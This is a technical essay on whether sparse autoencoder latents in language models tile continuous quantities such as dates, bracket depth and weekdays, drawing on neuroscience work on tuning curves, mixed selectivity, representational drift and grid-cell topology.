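The L1 penalty for tiling a circle is the same whatever angle the first tile starts from, so two training runs can learn different tiles, although both sets should span the same plane.

The same freedom is much greater without sparsity. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) shows that in a linear autoencoder, any rotation of the latents within their subspace leaves every reconstruction unchanged. A sparsity penalty normally removes this freedom, because most rotations make more latents active, but not for a perfect circle, which looks the same after any rotation. Real quantities are rarely so symmetrical. Some dates, for instance, occur far more often in text than others, which could lead different runs to the same tiles.

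The usual test of recurrence, a cosine of at least 0.7, does not detect that tiles on a flat circle have rotated, even when there are only four of them. With four evenly spaced tiles, every direction in the plane is within 45° of the nearest latent, and the cosine of 45° is 0.71. If latents fail the test, something other than this rotation must explain it, such as a feature that fills more dimensions.

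Gerasimov and colleagues, whose 96 training runs on GPT-2 showed that most latents recur almost always or almost never, also compared types of SAE. They call a latent stable if it has a match in at least 95% of the other runs, and unstable if it has one in at most 5%:

| SAE type | Average active latents | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
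| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |

The strictest TopK SAEs are the most stable, whereas they should be the least stable if sparsity caused the instability by forcing arbitrary cuts. This suggests that sparsity mostly reduces the freedom to choose directions. SAEs with an L1 penalty have hardly any unstable latents, although this is the penalty that rewards cutting up a circle. About 8% of latents in TopK SAEs were still unstable after 10 billion tokens, so longer training does not remove the instability.

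What the unstable latents respond to also makes curves an unlikely explanation for most of them. Many respond to word fragments, punctuation or capital letters. The word "substring" appears in 38.9% of their automatic explanations, compared with 11.3% for stable latents. The region they fill together in every run has an effective dimension of about 60% of the whole space. That is far too large to identify with a particular curve, though the region might contain many curves.

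Gerasimov and colleagues tested their explanation on artificial data with 100 on-or-off features in 32 dimensions. Eighty had unrelated directions, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. The SAEs found the first 80 in almost every run, but latents for the other 20 had a match only about a quarter of the time. Free rotation would produce the same pattern of a predictable subspace with unpredictable latents, yet this data contained no continuous feature. The pattern is therefore equally compatible with tiles and with discrete features that share too few dimensions. Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that shared subspaces explain every unstable latent.

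In a control experiment, the share of stable latents collapsed when SAEs were trained on a GPT-2 with random weights, although automatic explanations could still score well. The recurrence of latents in the trained model must therefore depend on something the model learned. But the stable latents may not be whole features, because tiles of a continuous feature would also be stable if SAEs placed the boundaries between them in a reproducible way.

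### Good reconstruction with different latents

Two dictionaries can reconstruct activations almost equally well and still have few latents in common. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 or 50 million activations with ones trained on 500 million. On Gemma 2 2B, SAEs trained on 5 million activations reconstructed almost as well as those trained on 500 million. But for one design related to TopK, only 2% of latents in the 5 million run had a match in the 500 million run, where a match required a cosine above 0.7 for both encoder and decoder directions. With 50 million activations, 29% had a match. For SAEs with an L1 penalty, the share rose from 28% to 47% over the same range. These comparisons vary the amount of data, not the random seed, but they show that low reconstruction error is poor evidence that training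 has settled on particular latents.

*PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks that solve physical equations, interprets a mean cosine of about 0.35 between matched latents from different seeds as a sign of different but equally valid decompositions. Low agreement alone can't establish this, because badly trained dictionaries would also disagree. It would take separate evidence that each dictionary describes the network correctly.

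Comparing when latents are active can reveal more than comparing their directions. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) uses optimal transport, a method for finding how to move material from one arrangement to another over the least total distance. Each latent holds an amount of material equal to its share of the dictionary's total squared strength. Two latents count as close if they tend to be active on the same inputs, and one latent's material may go to several others.

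In one small language model, a latent for words such as "mom" and "dad" sent 98.75% of its material to a single latent in another run, but supplied only 54.76% of what that latent received. The two latents were therefore related but not the same. Suvorikova and colleagues found that, across three larger models and two dictionary sizes, disagreement between seeds was concentrated in weak latents. The strongest latents, which held half the material, accounted for 16–29% of the disagreement, while the weakest, which held a tenth, accounted for 28–40%. This agrees with Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that unstable latents matter little for reconstruction.

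The method could detect the rotated tiles that the cosine test misses. If a second run shifted twelve non-overlapping tiles by half a tile, each old latent would be active with two new ones, and the version of the method that Suvorikova and colleagues use would divide the old latent's material between them. If the latents were instead discrete units with fixed positions, nearly all of each one's material would go to a single partner. However, Suvorikova and colleagues compared whole dictionaries, not the latents for one known quantity.

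### Drift in the brain

Neuroscientists have found a similar effect in animals, called representational drift. Over days or weeks, individual neurons change what they respond to, although the animal performs the task as well as before. In 2017 Laura Driscoll and colleagues followed neurons in the parietal cortex of mice that ran through a virtual maze. Many neurons came to respond to a different part of the task or stopped responding to the task, yet the population still carried information about where the mouse was and which way it would turn. The population's activity can therefore preserve the layout of a quantity even when the neurons that respond to each part of it change.

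The activity that persists over time is not always enough for a fixed readout to stay accurate. In 2021 Carl Schoonover and colleagues recorded responses to smells in the mouse olfactory cortex and trained a readout on the first day. After about a month its accuracy had fallen almost to chance. If the brain relies on such a population, the cells that receive its signals must adapt or use some part of the activity that changes less. Researchers also have to rule out changes in the animal's behaviour and errors in tracking cells between sessions.

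Retraining an SAE differs from drift because it doesn't change the model, so a readout fitted directly to the model's activations works equally well however many SAEs are trained. Further training of the model is more like drift, since it can change the model's neurons and activations. Drifting neurons also remain real parts of the brain. A neuron that responds to a different stretch of the maze next month still carries information about this stretch today, so a unit isn't an artefact just because its role changes.

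## What a tuning curve shows about a neuron or a latent

Researchers detect drift by comparing a neuron's tuning curves from different days, which assumes that the curve shows the neuron's role. Neuroscientists have argued for decades about how far that is true. This matters for SAEs because analysts usually make the case for a family of latents by plotting its tuning curves. A single curve, or a selected handful, shows much less than the complete set, which determines the shape of the code when combined with the decoder directions. Different sets of curves can still produce the same shape.

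### The peak and the flank

It is natural to describe an orientation cell by the angle at which it fires most. But near the top of a bell-shaped curve, the response hardly changes when the angle does, so the cell is a poor guide to small differences there. Fisher information makes this precise. For a response r to a stimulus with value θ, it is

J(θ) = −E[d² log p(r|θ) / dθ²]

where p(r|θ) is the probability of the response and E is the average over the responses that θ produces. J is large when those responses would be much less probable at slightly different values of θ. An unbiased estimate of θ cannot have a standard deviation below 1/√J.

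Suppose that spike counts follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. For this case, Kriegeskorte and Wei give the formula J = f′(θ)²/f(θ), where f is the tuning curve and f′ its slope. Let the curve be Gaussian with no baseline firing, so that f = A exp(−d²/2σ²), where A is the maximum, d the distance from the preferred value and σ the width. The slope is then −(d/σ²)f, and

J = (A d²/σ⁴) exp(−d²/2σ²)

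J is zero at the peak, where d is zero. As d increases, the d² factor raises J until the exponential's decay outweighs that growth. J is greatest at d = √2 σ, where the cell fires at 37% of its top rate.

If a cell's tuning curve has a maximum of 20 spikes and a width of 20°, turning the edge from 0° to 2° changes the expected count from 20 to 19.9, while the count typically varies by about 4.5 between presentations. Turning the edge from 28° to 30° changes the expected count from 7.5 to 6.5, while the count typically varies by 2.7.

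The position of the maximum depends on the noise and the baseline firing. If the noise is equally strong at every firing rate, J is proportional to the squared slope and is greatest one width from the peak. Baseline firing moves the maximum for a Poisson cell inwards, towards the same point. The information is zero at the peak in all these cases. In a large population of evenly spaced Poisson cells without baseline firing, the cells whose peaks lie within half a width of the stimulus fire 38% of the spikes and contribute 3% of the Fisher information.

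The peak can still be important. Fisher information concerns only neighbouring values, and an animal may also need to know roughly which part of the range a stimulus is in. Butts and Goldman (2006), in *Tuning Curves, Neuronal Variability, and Sensory Coding*, measured how much a response reduces uncertainty about the stimulus over the whole range, and averaged this over the responses that each stimulus evokes. For a typical bell-shaped curve with little noise, the best-encoded stimuli were 37° on either side of the peak, near the steepest part of the curve. With four times as much noise, the best-encoded stimulus was at the peak. Noise makes intermediate rates harder to tell apart, but a very high rate remains informative because few stimuli away from the peak can produce one.

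Real neurons fall on both sides of this transition. Butts and Goldman found that a visual cortex cell with an average firing rate best encoded stimuli at the peak of its tuning curve. A cell with three times that rate, and so relatively less noise, encoded stimuli on its flank slightly better. They also studied the cricket's four wind-sensitive neurons, which have broad tuning curves 90° apart. At the measured noise level, each neuron on its own best encoded winds 67° from its preferred direction. When they calculated what one neuron added to the other three, it added most near its flanks at that noise level, and most at its peak only when they increased the noise fivefold. *The influence of population size, noise strength and behavioral task* reports that the peak is best encoded only in small populations with high noise or short integration times.

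An analyst who names a latent after its strongest examples looks only at the peak of its tuning curve. Suppose a latent's strength follows a Gaussian curve that peaks at 90°F and has a width of 10°F. The inputs with at least 90% of the maximum strength lie between about 85°F and 95°F, so the label will be something like "hot weather". At 76°F, the latent still has 37% of its maximum strength, and that strength changes quickly with temperature, but the list of strongest examples includes none from this range. The label distinguishes hot weather from everything else well enough, but a reader may take a weak response for uncertain or faint evidence of heat when the text is about a mild day. Drawing examples from every level of strength would prevent much of this confusion.

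The argument about flanks is weaker for latents than for neurons because a model's activations have no such noise. If a latent's strength depended only on the temperature, the Fisher information would be infinite wherever the curve has any slope. Even close to the peak, the exact strength would narrow the temperature to two values, one on each side of the peak. But the surrounding text also affects a latent's strength, which blurs the curve. Butts and Goldman likewise count aspects of the stimulus that the plot leaves out as part of a neuron's variability. This blur can be measured by keeping the temperature fixed and changing the rest of the text. If the strength varies a lot, the peak is the more reliable part of the curve.

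A change of context can also affect many latents at once, so adding up their Fisher information as if they were independent neurons could greatly overstate how precisely they encode the temperature. The SAE's sparsity rule removes part of the tuning curve's flank. In a TopK SAE, a moderately active latent is set to zero whenever k others are stronger, so the outer part of its tuning curve depends on what else the text contains.

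### Tuning in networks that do not navigate

A clean tuning curve may have nothing to do with a system's function. In *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, Luo, Mok and Love looked for place cells in networks built to recognise objects. They placed a simulated agent in a virtual room and recorded 24 views in different directions from each of 289 positions. They passed every view through the networks, which included VGG-16, and fitted linear readouts to the units' responses. These readouts estimated the agent's position, heading and distance from the nearest wall much better than chance at positions left out of the fitting. Readouts from untrained networks with random weights also beat chance.

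Many single units met neuroscientists' criteria for place cells, head-direction cells and border cells, and most of them responded to a mixture of location, head direction and borders. Luo and colleagues then ranked the units by how well they met each criterion, removed the highest-ranked ones and fitted new readouts to the rest. Removing even a large share of the units hardly raised the readouts' errors, and removing the same number at random had a similar effect. Removing the units with the largest weights in the readout raised the errors more, although some spatial information remained.

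Place-like units appear in a random network because views from neighbouring positions look alike, so a unit that responds smoothly to the view also responds smoothly to position. For positions on a circle, the tuning curve can be written exactly. A unit that multiplies the two coordinates by random weights and adds the results computes w₁ cos θ + w₂ sin θ, a single wave with its peak at a random angle. Subtracting a threshold and applying a ReLU leaves one bump. A hundred such units will tile the circle without any training.

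The journal's reviewers thought that the paper claimed too much about the brain. Few of its units responded to position regardless of heading, and the example units were more weakly tuned than hippocampal cells. Place cells also keep working in the dark, when a network that depends on vision would have no input, and reading out a position is not the same as navigating. The authors replied that they were offering a null model, and that before crediting a cell type with a special role, a researcher should show that it does more than an object-recognition network already does. That is reasonable, but their removal experiment supports only a limited conclusion. They fitted a new readout after each removal, so it could use the remaining units instead. The experiment shows that spatial information is widespread, but a fixed readout that relied on the removed units might still fail.

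For a latent, the equivalent null model is an SAE trained on the activations of the same AI model with random weights. Gerasimov and colleagues used this control to test recurrence, and it would be useful in any study that presents tuning curves for years or temperatures.

An SAE can also create localised tuning from a code that lacks it. *Slowness and Sparseness Lead to Place, Head-Direction, and Spatial-View Cells* (Franzius, Sprekeler and Wiskott, 2007) describes a network trained to extract slowly changing quantities from the visual input of a simulated animal. The network produced a distributed code for position and direction, and a final sparse-coding step turned this into localised responses. Only the animal's movement determined whether these responses resembled place cells, head-direction cells or spatial-view cells. An SAE also applies sparse coding to a distributed code, so its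 latents may be narrowly tuned because of that step, and the quantity they seem tuned to may depend on the training texts.

### Types or mixtures

Place cells may not be a separate type of cell in the hippocampus. *All active hippocampal pyramidal cells are place cells* (2025) compared mouse recordings to simulated populations with different proportions of place cells. In familiar surroundings, the best estimate was that every recorded neuron was a place cell. In new surroundings, many cells that a standard test would reject also responded to position, but their place fields were unstable.

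The wider dispute is about mixed selectivity, where a neuron's firing depends on more than one variable. Mattia Rigotti and colleagues made an influential case for its importance in 2013, and Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016) review the theory. Suppose that a is 1 when a stimulus is on the left and 0 otherwise, that b is 1 when it is bright and 0 otherwise, and that an animal must respond when exactly one of the two is 1. A readout that applies a single threshold to a weighted sum of a neuron for a and a neuron for b cannot do this, because if each variable alone pushes the sum over the threshold, both together will too. Adding a neuron that responds to a + b does not help, since the readout could already form that sum. Adding a neuron that responds only when both are 1 does, because the readout can then compute a + b − 2ab, which is 1 exactly when the animal should respond.

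*The implications of categorical and category-free mixed selectivity on representational geometries* (Kaufman, Benna and colleagues, 2022) explains that such nonlinear mixing gives a population more dimensions, which lets a simple readout solve more tasks. But one neuron's response no longer identifies either variable.

Neurons with mixed selectivity could still come in types, if many of them mixed the variables in the same way. Posani, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional*, tested this with recordings of about 14,000 neurons from 43 regions of the mouse cortex. The mice turned a wheel to move a picture to the middle of a screen. The researchers estimated how strongly each neuron's firing depended on eight variables, including which side the picture appeared on, its contrast, the mouse's choice and the movement of its whiskers. They used these eight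 estimates to represent each neuron as a point in an eight-dimensional space.

Posani and colleagues divided the points in each region into groups with k-means, a standard clustering method, and calculated the silhouette score, which measures how much closer points are to their own group than to the nearest other group. K-means returns groups even when the data has none, so the score means little by itself. For comparison, they repeatedly generated the same number of points from a single Gaussian with the same mean and covariance, and grouped them the same way. Some of the groups that looked convincing in the primary visual cortex also appeared in this artificial data.

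Only the primary visual area, the primary auditory area and part of the primary touch area showed stronger grouping than the Gaussian cloud after correction for the number of tests. One prefrontal area had groups that looked clear in a plot but were no better than those in the artificial data. Grouping generally weakened from sensory to cognitive areas. *Nature* published a later version of the study in 2026. In the Zuckerman Institute's *Upending Decades of Debate, Scientists Discover Most Neurons are Jacks-of-All-Trades*, co-author Stefano Fusi calls specialised neurons "the exceptions".

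Other studies disagree. *Categorical encoding of decision variables in orbitofrontal cortex* used cluster analysis to argue that neurons in orbitofrontal cortex do fall into types. *Reusable modular architecture enables flexible cognitive operations* used a test called ePAIRS to compare response profiles in prefrontal and parietal cortex with a Gaussian distribution, and found a clear difference. This is weaker evidence for types than finding separate groups would be, because a single cloud can also be non-Gaussian. Salimian, Grier and Kaufman found four subpopulations among nearly 40,000 neurons in the sensorimotor cortex of mice, each spread over all the areas they recorded.

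Liam Paninski, another of the study's authors, argues in The Transmitter's *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories* that the disagreement arises partly because single-electrode studies can overlook quieter neurons that respond to many things. But the cortex-wide study covered only one task, and neurons might form types with respect to something that task never varied. Its regression also explained only 16% of the variance in a neuron's activity on average. Some regions had few usable neurons (the minimum was 50), which makes real groups harder to detect.

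The Gaussian comparison would be too weak a test for latents. Their activations cannot be negative, and training pushes each latent to respond to few inputs, so their response profiles would probably look non-Gaussian whatever the model contained. An SAE trained on a model with random weights would be a fairer comparison.

A clustering test would, however, suit comparing peaks between separately trained SAEs. An analyst could pool the preferred temperatures of latents from twenty SAEs and test whether they cluster more than the frequency of each temperature in the texts would explain.

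Mixed selectivity also limits what a curve along one quantity can show. Three of the latents that Gurnee and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku would look nearly identical if plotted against character count alone, although they respond differently to line width.

### How sorting makes a sequence

Studies of tiling often show a grid with one row for each neuron and one column for each position or moment. Researchers rescale each row to its own maximum and sort the rows by where that maximum falls. A bright diagonal band suggests that the neurons are active in turn.

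Random numbers produce the same band. If the rows for 100 neurons are filled with independent random numbers at 20 positions, every row still has a highest value. Rescaling turns that value into a 1, and sorting lines up the 1s along the diagonal. If the numbers come from a normal distribution, the highest of 20 is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so every neuron will also appear to have a clear preference. *Neuronal activation sequences in lateral prefrontal cortex encode visuospatial working memory* notes that sorting may produce sequences in shuffled or random data, and compares its own sequences with shuffled data for this reason.

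Sorting the cells using one part of the data and plotting their activity in the other part exposes the problem. *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* orders the cells by their peaks on odd-numbered trials and plots their activity on even-numbered trials. *Dentate granule cells encode auditory decisions after reinforcement learning in rats* describes the same check with random halves, to avoid "false positive" sequences. In the example with random numbers, the highest position in one half of the data has only a 1 in 20 chance of being the highest in the other half. The band therefore disappears, and the average response at the supposed peak falls to the overall mean, whereas a real sequence remains visible.

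A second method is to break the relation between the spikes and the task, then check whether the sequence remains. *Dissociated sequential activity and stimulus encoding in the dorsomedial striatum* shifted each neuron's spikes by a random amount of time relative to the rat's behaviour. In the shifted data, the order of the peaks during ten-second delays no longer predicted the order during five-second delays. Sorting alone therefore could not have produced the band in the real data.

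The danger is greater with a dictionary because the analyst first has to choose which latents to plot. In a dictionary of 16,384 latents, if one untuned latent in a thousand looks tuned by chance, about 16 will, nearly enough to fill a 20-row figure. Repeating the same texts would not help, because both halves of the data would agree perfectly even if the pattern were accidental.

The two halves must therefore contain different texts. Tokens from one document share a topic and a style, so they should all go into the same half. An analyst can choose and order the latents on one half and draw the curves from the other. A stricter version would choose temperature latents with a fixed sentence template and then plot their activations on ordinary weather reports.

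### Bracket depth and the size of numbers

*Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (Bassi and Tomar, 2026) looked for tiling in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3-4B. It covered several quantities that have a natural order: the depth of nested brackets (0 to 10), the indentation of Python code (0 to 5), the row and column in a table, and the size of a number, measured by its power of ten (0 to 8).

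For the two Gemma models, they took public SAEs with about 16,000 latents at four layers and calculated each latent's average strength for every value. They kept latents that were active on more than 5% of the tokens and selected the 20 whose averages varied most. They called a latent selective if its peak was more than three times its mean, and monotonic if its curve only rose or only fell, approximately. These are the counts out of 20 at the layer with the most selective latents:

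| Quantity | Gemma 2 2B: selective | Gemma 2 2B: monotonic | Gemma 2 9B: selective | Gemma 2 9B: monotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket depth | 15 | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| Indentation | 7 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Table row | 8 | 2 | 10 | 1 |
| Size of number | 12 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Bassi and Tomar conclude that latents tile bracket depth cleanly. Their examples from Gemma 2 2B are a latent for depth 0, one whose activation rises steadily with depth, and one that peaks at the greatest depth. Many latents were also selective for the size of numbers, but their tuning curves were erratic, and none was monotonic in either model. A linear readout still estimated number size with an R² of 0.54 to 0.69 on held-out data at each model's best layer. So a quantity can be readable from the activations even when no orderly family of latents represents it.

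The selectivity counts alone would not have shown the difference, since Gemma 2 9B had slightly more selective latents for the numbers than for the brackets. The monotonic count is also a poor measure of tiling, because a tile in the middle of a range should rise and then fall, so a perfect set of tiles would have few monotonic members. The evidence against tiling for numbers is therefore the erratic shape of the curves rather than the zeros in the table. Peaked and monotonic tuning are both common in animals, and *How Behavioral Constraints May Determine Optimal Sensory Representations* (Salinas, 2006) argues that the better choice depends on what later stages do with the signal.

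That erratic shape may partly come from the texts, which were ordinary web pages. Many four-digit numbers on such pages are likely to be years, so a latent for years would look selective for numbers in the thousands even though it doesn't represent size. Latents for prices or populations would add peaks at other sizes. Changing only the number in a fixed sentence would separate the effect of size from the effect of subject.

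The result for brackets is weaker than it looks. A readout of depth reached at least 99% accuracy on its training data but only 53% to 57% on held-out data, where chance is 9%. Bassi and Tomar suggest that the readout learned which bracket characters went with which depths. In Gemma 2 2B, the average activations for depths 2 to 10 were nearly identical, while the average for depth 0 was far from them. With one such outlier, a single direction will account for most of the variance among the averages, even if the model does not distinguish depth 4 from depth 7. The evidence fits a distinction between outside and inside brackets at least as well as it fits a scale of depth.

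The showcase latent for depth 0 supports this reading. It also ranked in the top 20 for other quantities, as did three other latents that mainly detected a value of zero. Bassi and Tomar suggest that these latents respond to the beginning of a structure. Someone who had seen only the bracket plot would have called the showcase latent a depth latent. The researchers do not report checking the tuning curves on texts that they had not used to select the latents, so selection could have made some of the other curves look tidier too.

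They explain the contrast between the quantities by how easily the model can get each one from the current token. Bracket depth is an odd example of an easy one, since the same closing bracket can occur at depth 1 or depth 9. Indentation is better evidence of an ordered computation. In Qwen3-4B, the attention heads that most changed the distances between indentation levels kept the levels in order, while the heads that most changed the distances between numbers of different sizes did not keep the numbers in order. Qwen3-4B had no public SAEs, so we don't know whether latents would tile indentation more cleanly in that model.

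### Checks for a family of latents

A claim that a group of latents tiles a continuous quantity should come with at least these checks:

- The analyst chooses and orders the latents on one set of documents, draws their curves from another, and reports how many latents the search covered.
- The plots include every value and the spread between contexts, and keep secondary peaks. Labels take account of weak and medium responses as well as the strongest ones.
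- The same search on a model with random weights, with its own SAE, finds clearly less orderly curves.
- The order of the peaks stays the same when the analyst changes something else, such as the subject of the text, the exact tokens or the position in the document.
- The latents' strengths distinguish neighbouring values throughout the range on held-out texts, not just one end of the range from the rest.

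For bracket depth, the last check would be to leave out depth 0 and estimate depths 1 to 10 from the latents alone, on code with bracket patterns that the analyst had not used to choose those latents.

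## Whether the curve is in the model or in the analysis

Checks on a family of latents assume that there is a curve for the latents to tile, but the curve is also a product of analysis. Researchers choose the inputs, average the activations for each value, project the averages onto a few directions and join the points. Any of these steps can add structure that the model lacks. Neuroscientists had the same problem when they began to look for shapes in recordings of hundreds of cells.

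### How to establish a shape

Most analyses start with principal component analysis. It finds the direction along which the data vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining variance, and so on. The number of components needed to reach, say, 95% of the variance is the linear dimension, which in practice serves as an estimate of the embedding dimension. It can be far larger than the intrinsic dimension, as De and Chaudhuri (2023) show in *Common population codes produce extremely nonlinear neural manifolds*. Suppose that neurons have Gaussian tuning curves of width σ, evenly spaced around a circle of length 1. The linear dimension is then about

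L = 1.96/(√2 πσ) ≈ 0.44/σ

Describing the response takes nine components at a width of 0.05 and 44 at a width of 0.01, although a single angle determines the whole response. Narrower bumps need more components because they contain more waves. When neurons encode several variables, the number of components grows exponentially with the number of variables. For eight variables, De and Chaudhuri get a linear dimension above 600,000 even with broad tuning. Treating each component as a separate variable would therefore greatly overestimate how many variables the neurons represent.

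One can instead estimate the intrinsic dimension by counting the data points within a small distance of a given point. Doubling that distance roughly doubles the count on a curve and quadruples it on a surface. This method needs many points close together, so it can't be used on seven weekday averages. It also fails at distances smaller than the noise, where the points scatter in every direction.

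Neither number distinguishes a ring from an open curve. Persistent homology does, by counting holes. It places a ball around every data point and grows all the balls at the same rate. As the balls overlap, they join into connected pieces, enclose holes and eventually fill them. The method records the radii at which each hole appears and disappears, and researchers draw the interval between them as a bar. Accidental holes soon fill up, so a long bar reflects the overall layout of the data. A ring has one long bar for a loop. A sphere has none for loops and one for the cavity inside. A torus, the surface of a doughnut, has two for loops, one around the tube and one around the central hole, and one for the cavity. All three also have a long bar for being in one piece.

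But a long bar does not show that a ring is continuous. With seven points evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, the balls around the points meet at radius 0.43 and enclose a hole that lasts until radius 1. With 700 points, the hole appears at radius 0.004. One therefore has to look at where the bar starts to find out whether the data fill the gaps.

Chung and Abbott describe how researchers used persistent homology to find a ring in the activity of head-direction cells, which signal which way an animal is facing. They also warn that popular nonlinear methods such as Isomap and UMAP assume a simple topology and can fail on more complex shapes.

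### The torus of grid cells

Grid cells, in the entorhinal cortex next to the hippocampus, are the most thorough example. Each cell fires at many places in a room, which form the corners of a lattice of equilateral triangles. Within a group of cells called a module, the lattices have the same spacing and orientation but are shifted from one another. When the rat walks one spacing along the lattice, the whole module returns to its earlier pattern of activity. The activity therefore repeats in two directions, so the module's activity patterns form a torus, the surface made by joining the opposite edges of a flat patch.

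Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022), in *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, recorded 7,671 cells in three rats and identified six modules. They focused on the cells that signaled position but not heading, 65 to 149 per module while the rats foraged in an open box. They smoothed the spikes, kept the 15,000 moments with the most activity, reduced them to six principal components and thinned them to 1,200 points. All six modules had the four long bars of a torus. As a control, they repeated the analysis 1,000 times, each time shifting each cell's spikes in time by a random amount. This preserves each cell's own rhythm but destroys the timing between cells. The real bars were longer than any from the shifted data.

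Four bars alone don't prove that the shape is a torus, because a sphere with two loops attached has the same four. *Modeled grid cells aligned by a flexible attractor* explains that homology determines the shape only if the space is locally two-dimensional, has no edges or singular points, and is orientable. Gardner and colleagues therefore used the two loops to assign every moment a position on the torus, and found that most cells fired at a single place on it. In five of the six modules, this position predicted a cell's firing in the box better than the rat's real position did. To keep the comparison fair, they fitted the torus to data from a different environment and left out the cell being predicted.

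The other environment was a track shaped like a wagon wheel, which distorted the triangular firing patterns but not the torus. The cells also kept their places on the torus, with an average correlation of 0.79 between their maps in the two environments, compared with 0.01 after shuffling. The torus appeared in five modules during REM sleep and in four during slow-wave sleep. In one of the modules where it was missing during slow-wave sleep, it appeared when the researchers analysed only the 69 cells that fire in bursts. The sleep result is the strongest evidence that the shape belongs to the brain, because a sleeping rat is not moving smoothly through a room. *Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior* later reported the torus in mice that ran on a wheel with their heads fixed.

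Even this result depends partly on how the data are processed. *The role of oscillations in grid cells' toroidal topology* (di Sarra, Jha and Roudi, 2025) reanalysed the open-box recordings. Moving each spike by a random amount, typically a few tenths of a second, destroyed the torus but hardly changed the triangular firing maps. The torus also became much less clear when they analysed random moments instead of the most active ones. They conclude that brain rhythms, which make the cells fire together, help to reveal the shape. Simulated cells with no connections between them also produced a torus when a shared rhythm modulated their firing. This weakens the argument, which Gardner and colleagues also make, that the torus is evidence for a particular kind of wiring. It does not account for the torus during sleep, which di Sarra and colleagues did not analyse.

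### Arches and false waves

A researcher who plots the average activations for a series of temperatures will often see an arch. In 2023, Maxwell Shinn showed that principal component analysis produces waves from data that contain none, provided that the data are smooth. Suppose that t runs from 0 at the coldest temperature to 1 at the hottest, and that two activations are more alike the closer their temperatures are. The first two components are then close to

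x = cos πt and y = cos 2πt

With x = cos πt and y = cos 2πt, every point lies on the parabola y = 2x² − 1. The same arch would appear for ages or sentence lengths, and even a random walk in many dimensions gives such curves.

The averages may really lie near the arch, but the arch shows only that similarity falls with distance along the scale. Nor does a wave in a component show that the model computes with waves. The ripples in Claude 3.5 Haiku's character-count curve would have meant little without the analysis of the attention heads that use them. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023), a commentary on Shinn's work, illustrates the wider problem with three sets of points that have identical principal components: a featureless cloud, a mixture of several clouds, and a dinosaur drawn with a single line.

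Averaging activations by label can also create a curve, as it did for the season features that were strictly on or off. The average then lies where no single activation does. If the analyst draws a smooth line through the averages, every point between them comes from the interpolation method.

### Seven weekdays

The weekday circle has been the standard example of a continuous feature in a language model. In 2024, Joshua Engels and colleagues reported that the activations for the seven days form a circle in calendar order. They also found that adding an early time of day moved an activation towards the previous day, and a late time moved it towards the next. This suggested that positions between two days might represent the hours between them.

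A simpler possible explanation for the circle is that the order of the days also shapes the statistics of text. Karkada and colleagues derive the circle of months from how often months occur near one another, and the same reasoning applies to days. Suppose that each day has a similarity of 1 with itself, 0.5 with the days before and after it, and 0 with the rest. The similarities follow the same pattern for every day, so their principal components are waves around the week. The pair of waves with one cycle per week places the days on a circle and accounts for 65% of the variance that remains after subtracting the mean. Seven separate words can therefore produce a circle without any representation of the hours between them.

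Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, Not a Ring*, tested whether anything in the model corresponds to the space between the days. They worked mainly with Llama 3.1 8B. Following earlier research, they averaged the activations for each day over sentence templates and drew a smooth closed curve through the seven averages.

They first measured how sensitive the model is to small changes at different points on the curve. Earlier experiments had found that a model's normal activations tend to lie where small changes have little effect on later layers. In sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train", they moved the weekday token's activation at layer 2 and measured the effect on the layer 28 activation at the end of the sentence. Steps along the curve had little effect near a weekday and a large effect between weekdays. In Llama, the later activation was 3.7 times as sensitive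 between weekdays as it was at a weekday. The ratio was 6.7 in Mistral 7B but only 1.3 in GPT-2 XL. Blocking the names of the days from the output weakened the pattern but did not remove it.

The spokes of the title are the lines from the centre of the circle through each day, along which sensitivity stayed low. They are less striking when sensitivity is averaged over all directions of change, because it was then only 12% higher between the days in Llama, 30% in Mistral and 1% in GPT-2 XL. The steps along the curve may also show how later layers treat a position rather than what it represents, since a model could hold a continuous value and then round it to the nearest day. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that researchers don't yet know whether low sensitivity reliably identifies normal activations.

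In the other tests, the researchers looked for inputs whose activations fall between the days. They used sentences of the form "It was [time] on [day]" with 22 different hours. Almost all (99.8%) of the variation among the averages for different hours lay outside the plane of the circle. Early and late hours did move the activation around the circle, as Engels and colleagues had found, but by at most 6.3°. Neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart, so the hours covered only about a quarter of the range that a continuous clock would need. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved the activation by similar amounts. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, whereas an equally large move in the direction that separates late from early hours changed it by one to two hours.

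To test whether positions between days represented uncertainty, they wrote sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." If so, an even split between two days should have put the activation between them. Instead, the activation stayed near one day's spoke and moved 21% to 27% closer to the centre. When the sentence favoured the other day, 76% to 95% of the activations lay along that day's spoke. Averaging both groups would have given a point between the days, where there were few activations. The groups separated cleanly only for days two or three apart, so the result is least clear for neighbouring days.

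Finally, they took 49,678 excerpts of web text that ended in the name of a day. At first the circle seemed full, because activations for the same day were scattered over a typical distance of 0.65 radii, and neighbouring days were only 0.90 radii apart. To find the cause, they replaced the last word of each excerpt with each of the other six days and subtracted the average of the seven versions. The scatter fell to 0.23 radii and seven separate clusters appeared, because the preceding text had mostly shifted all seven days together without rotating the circle.

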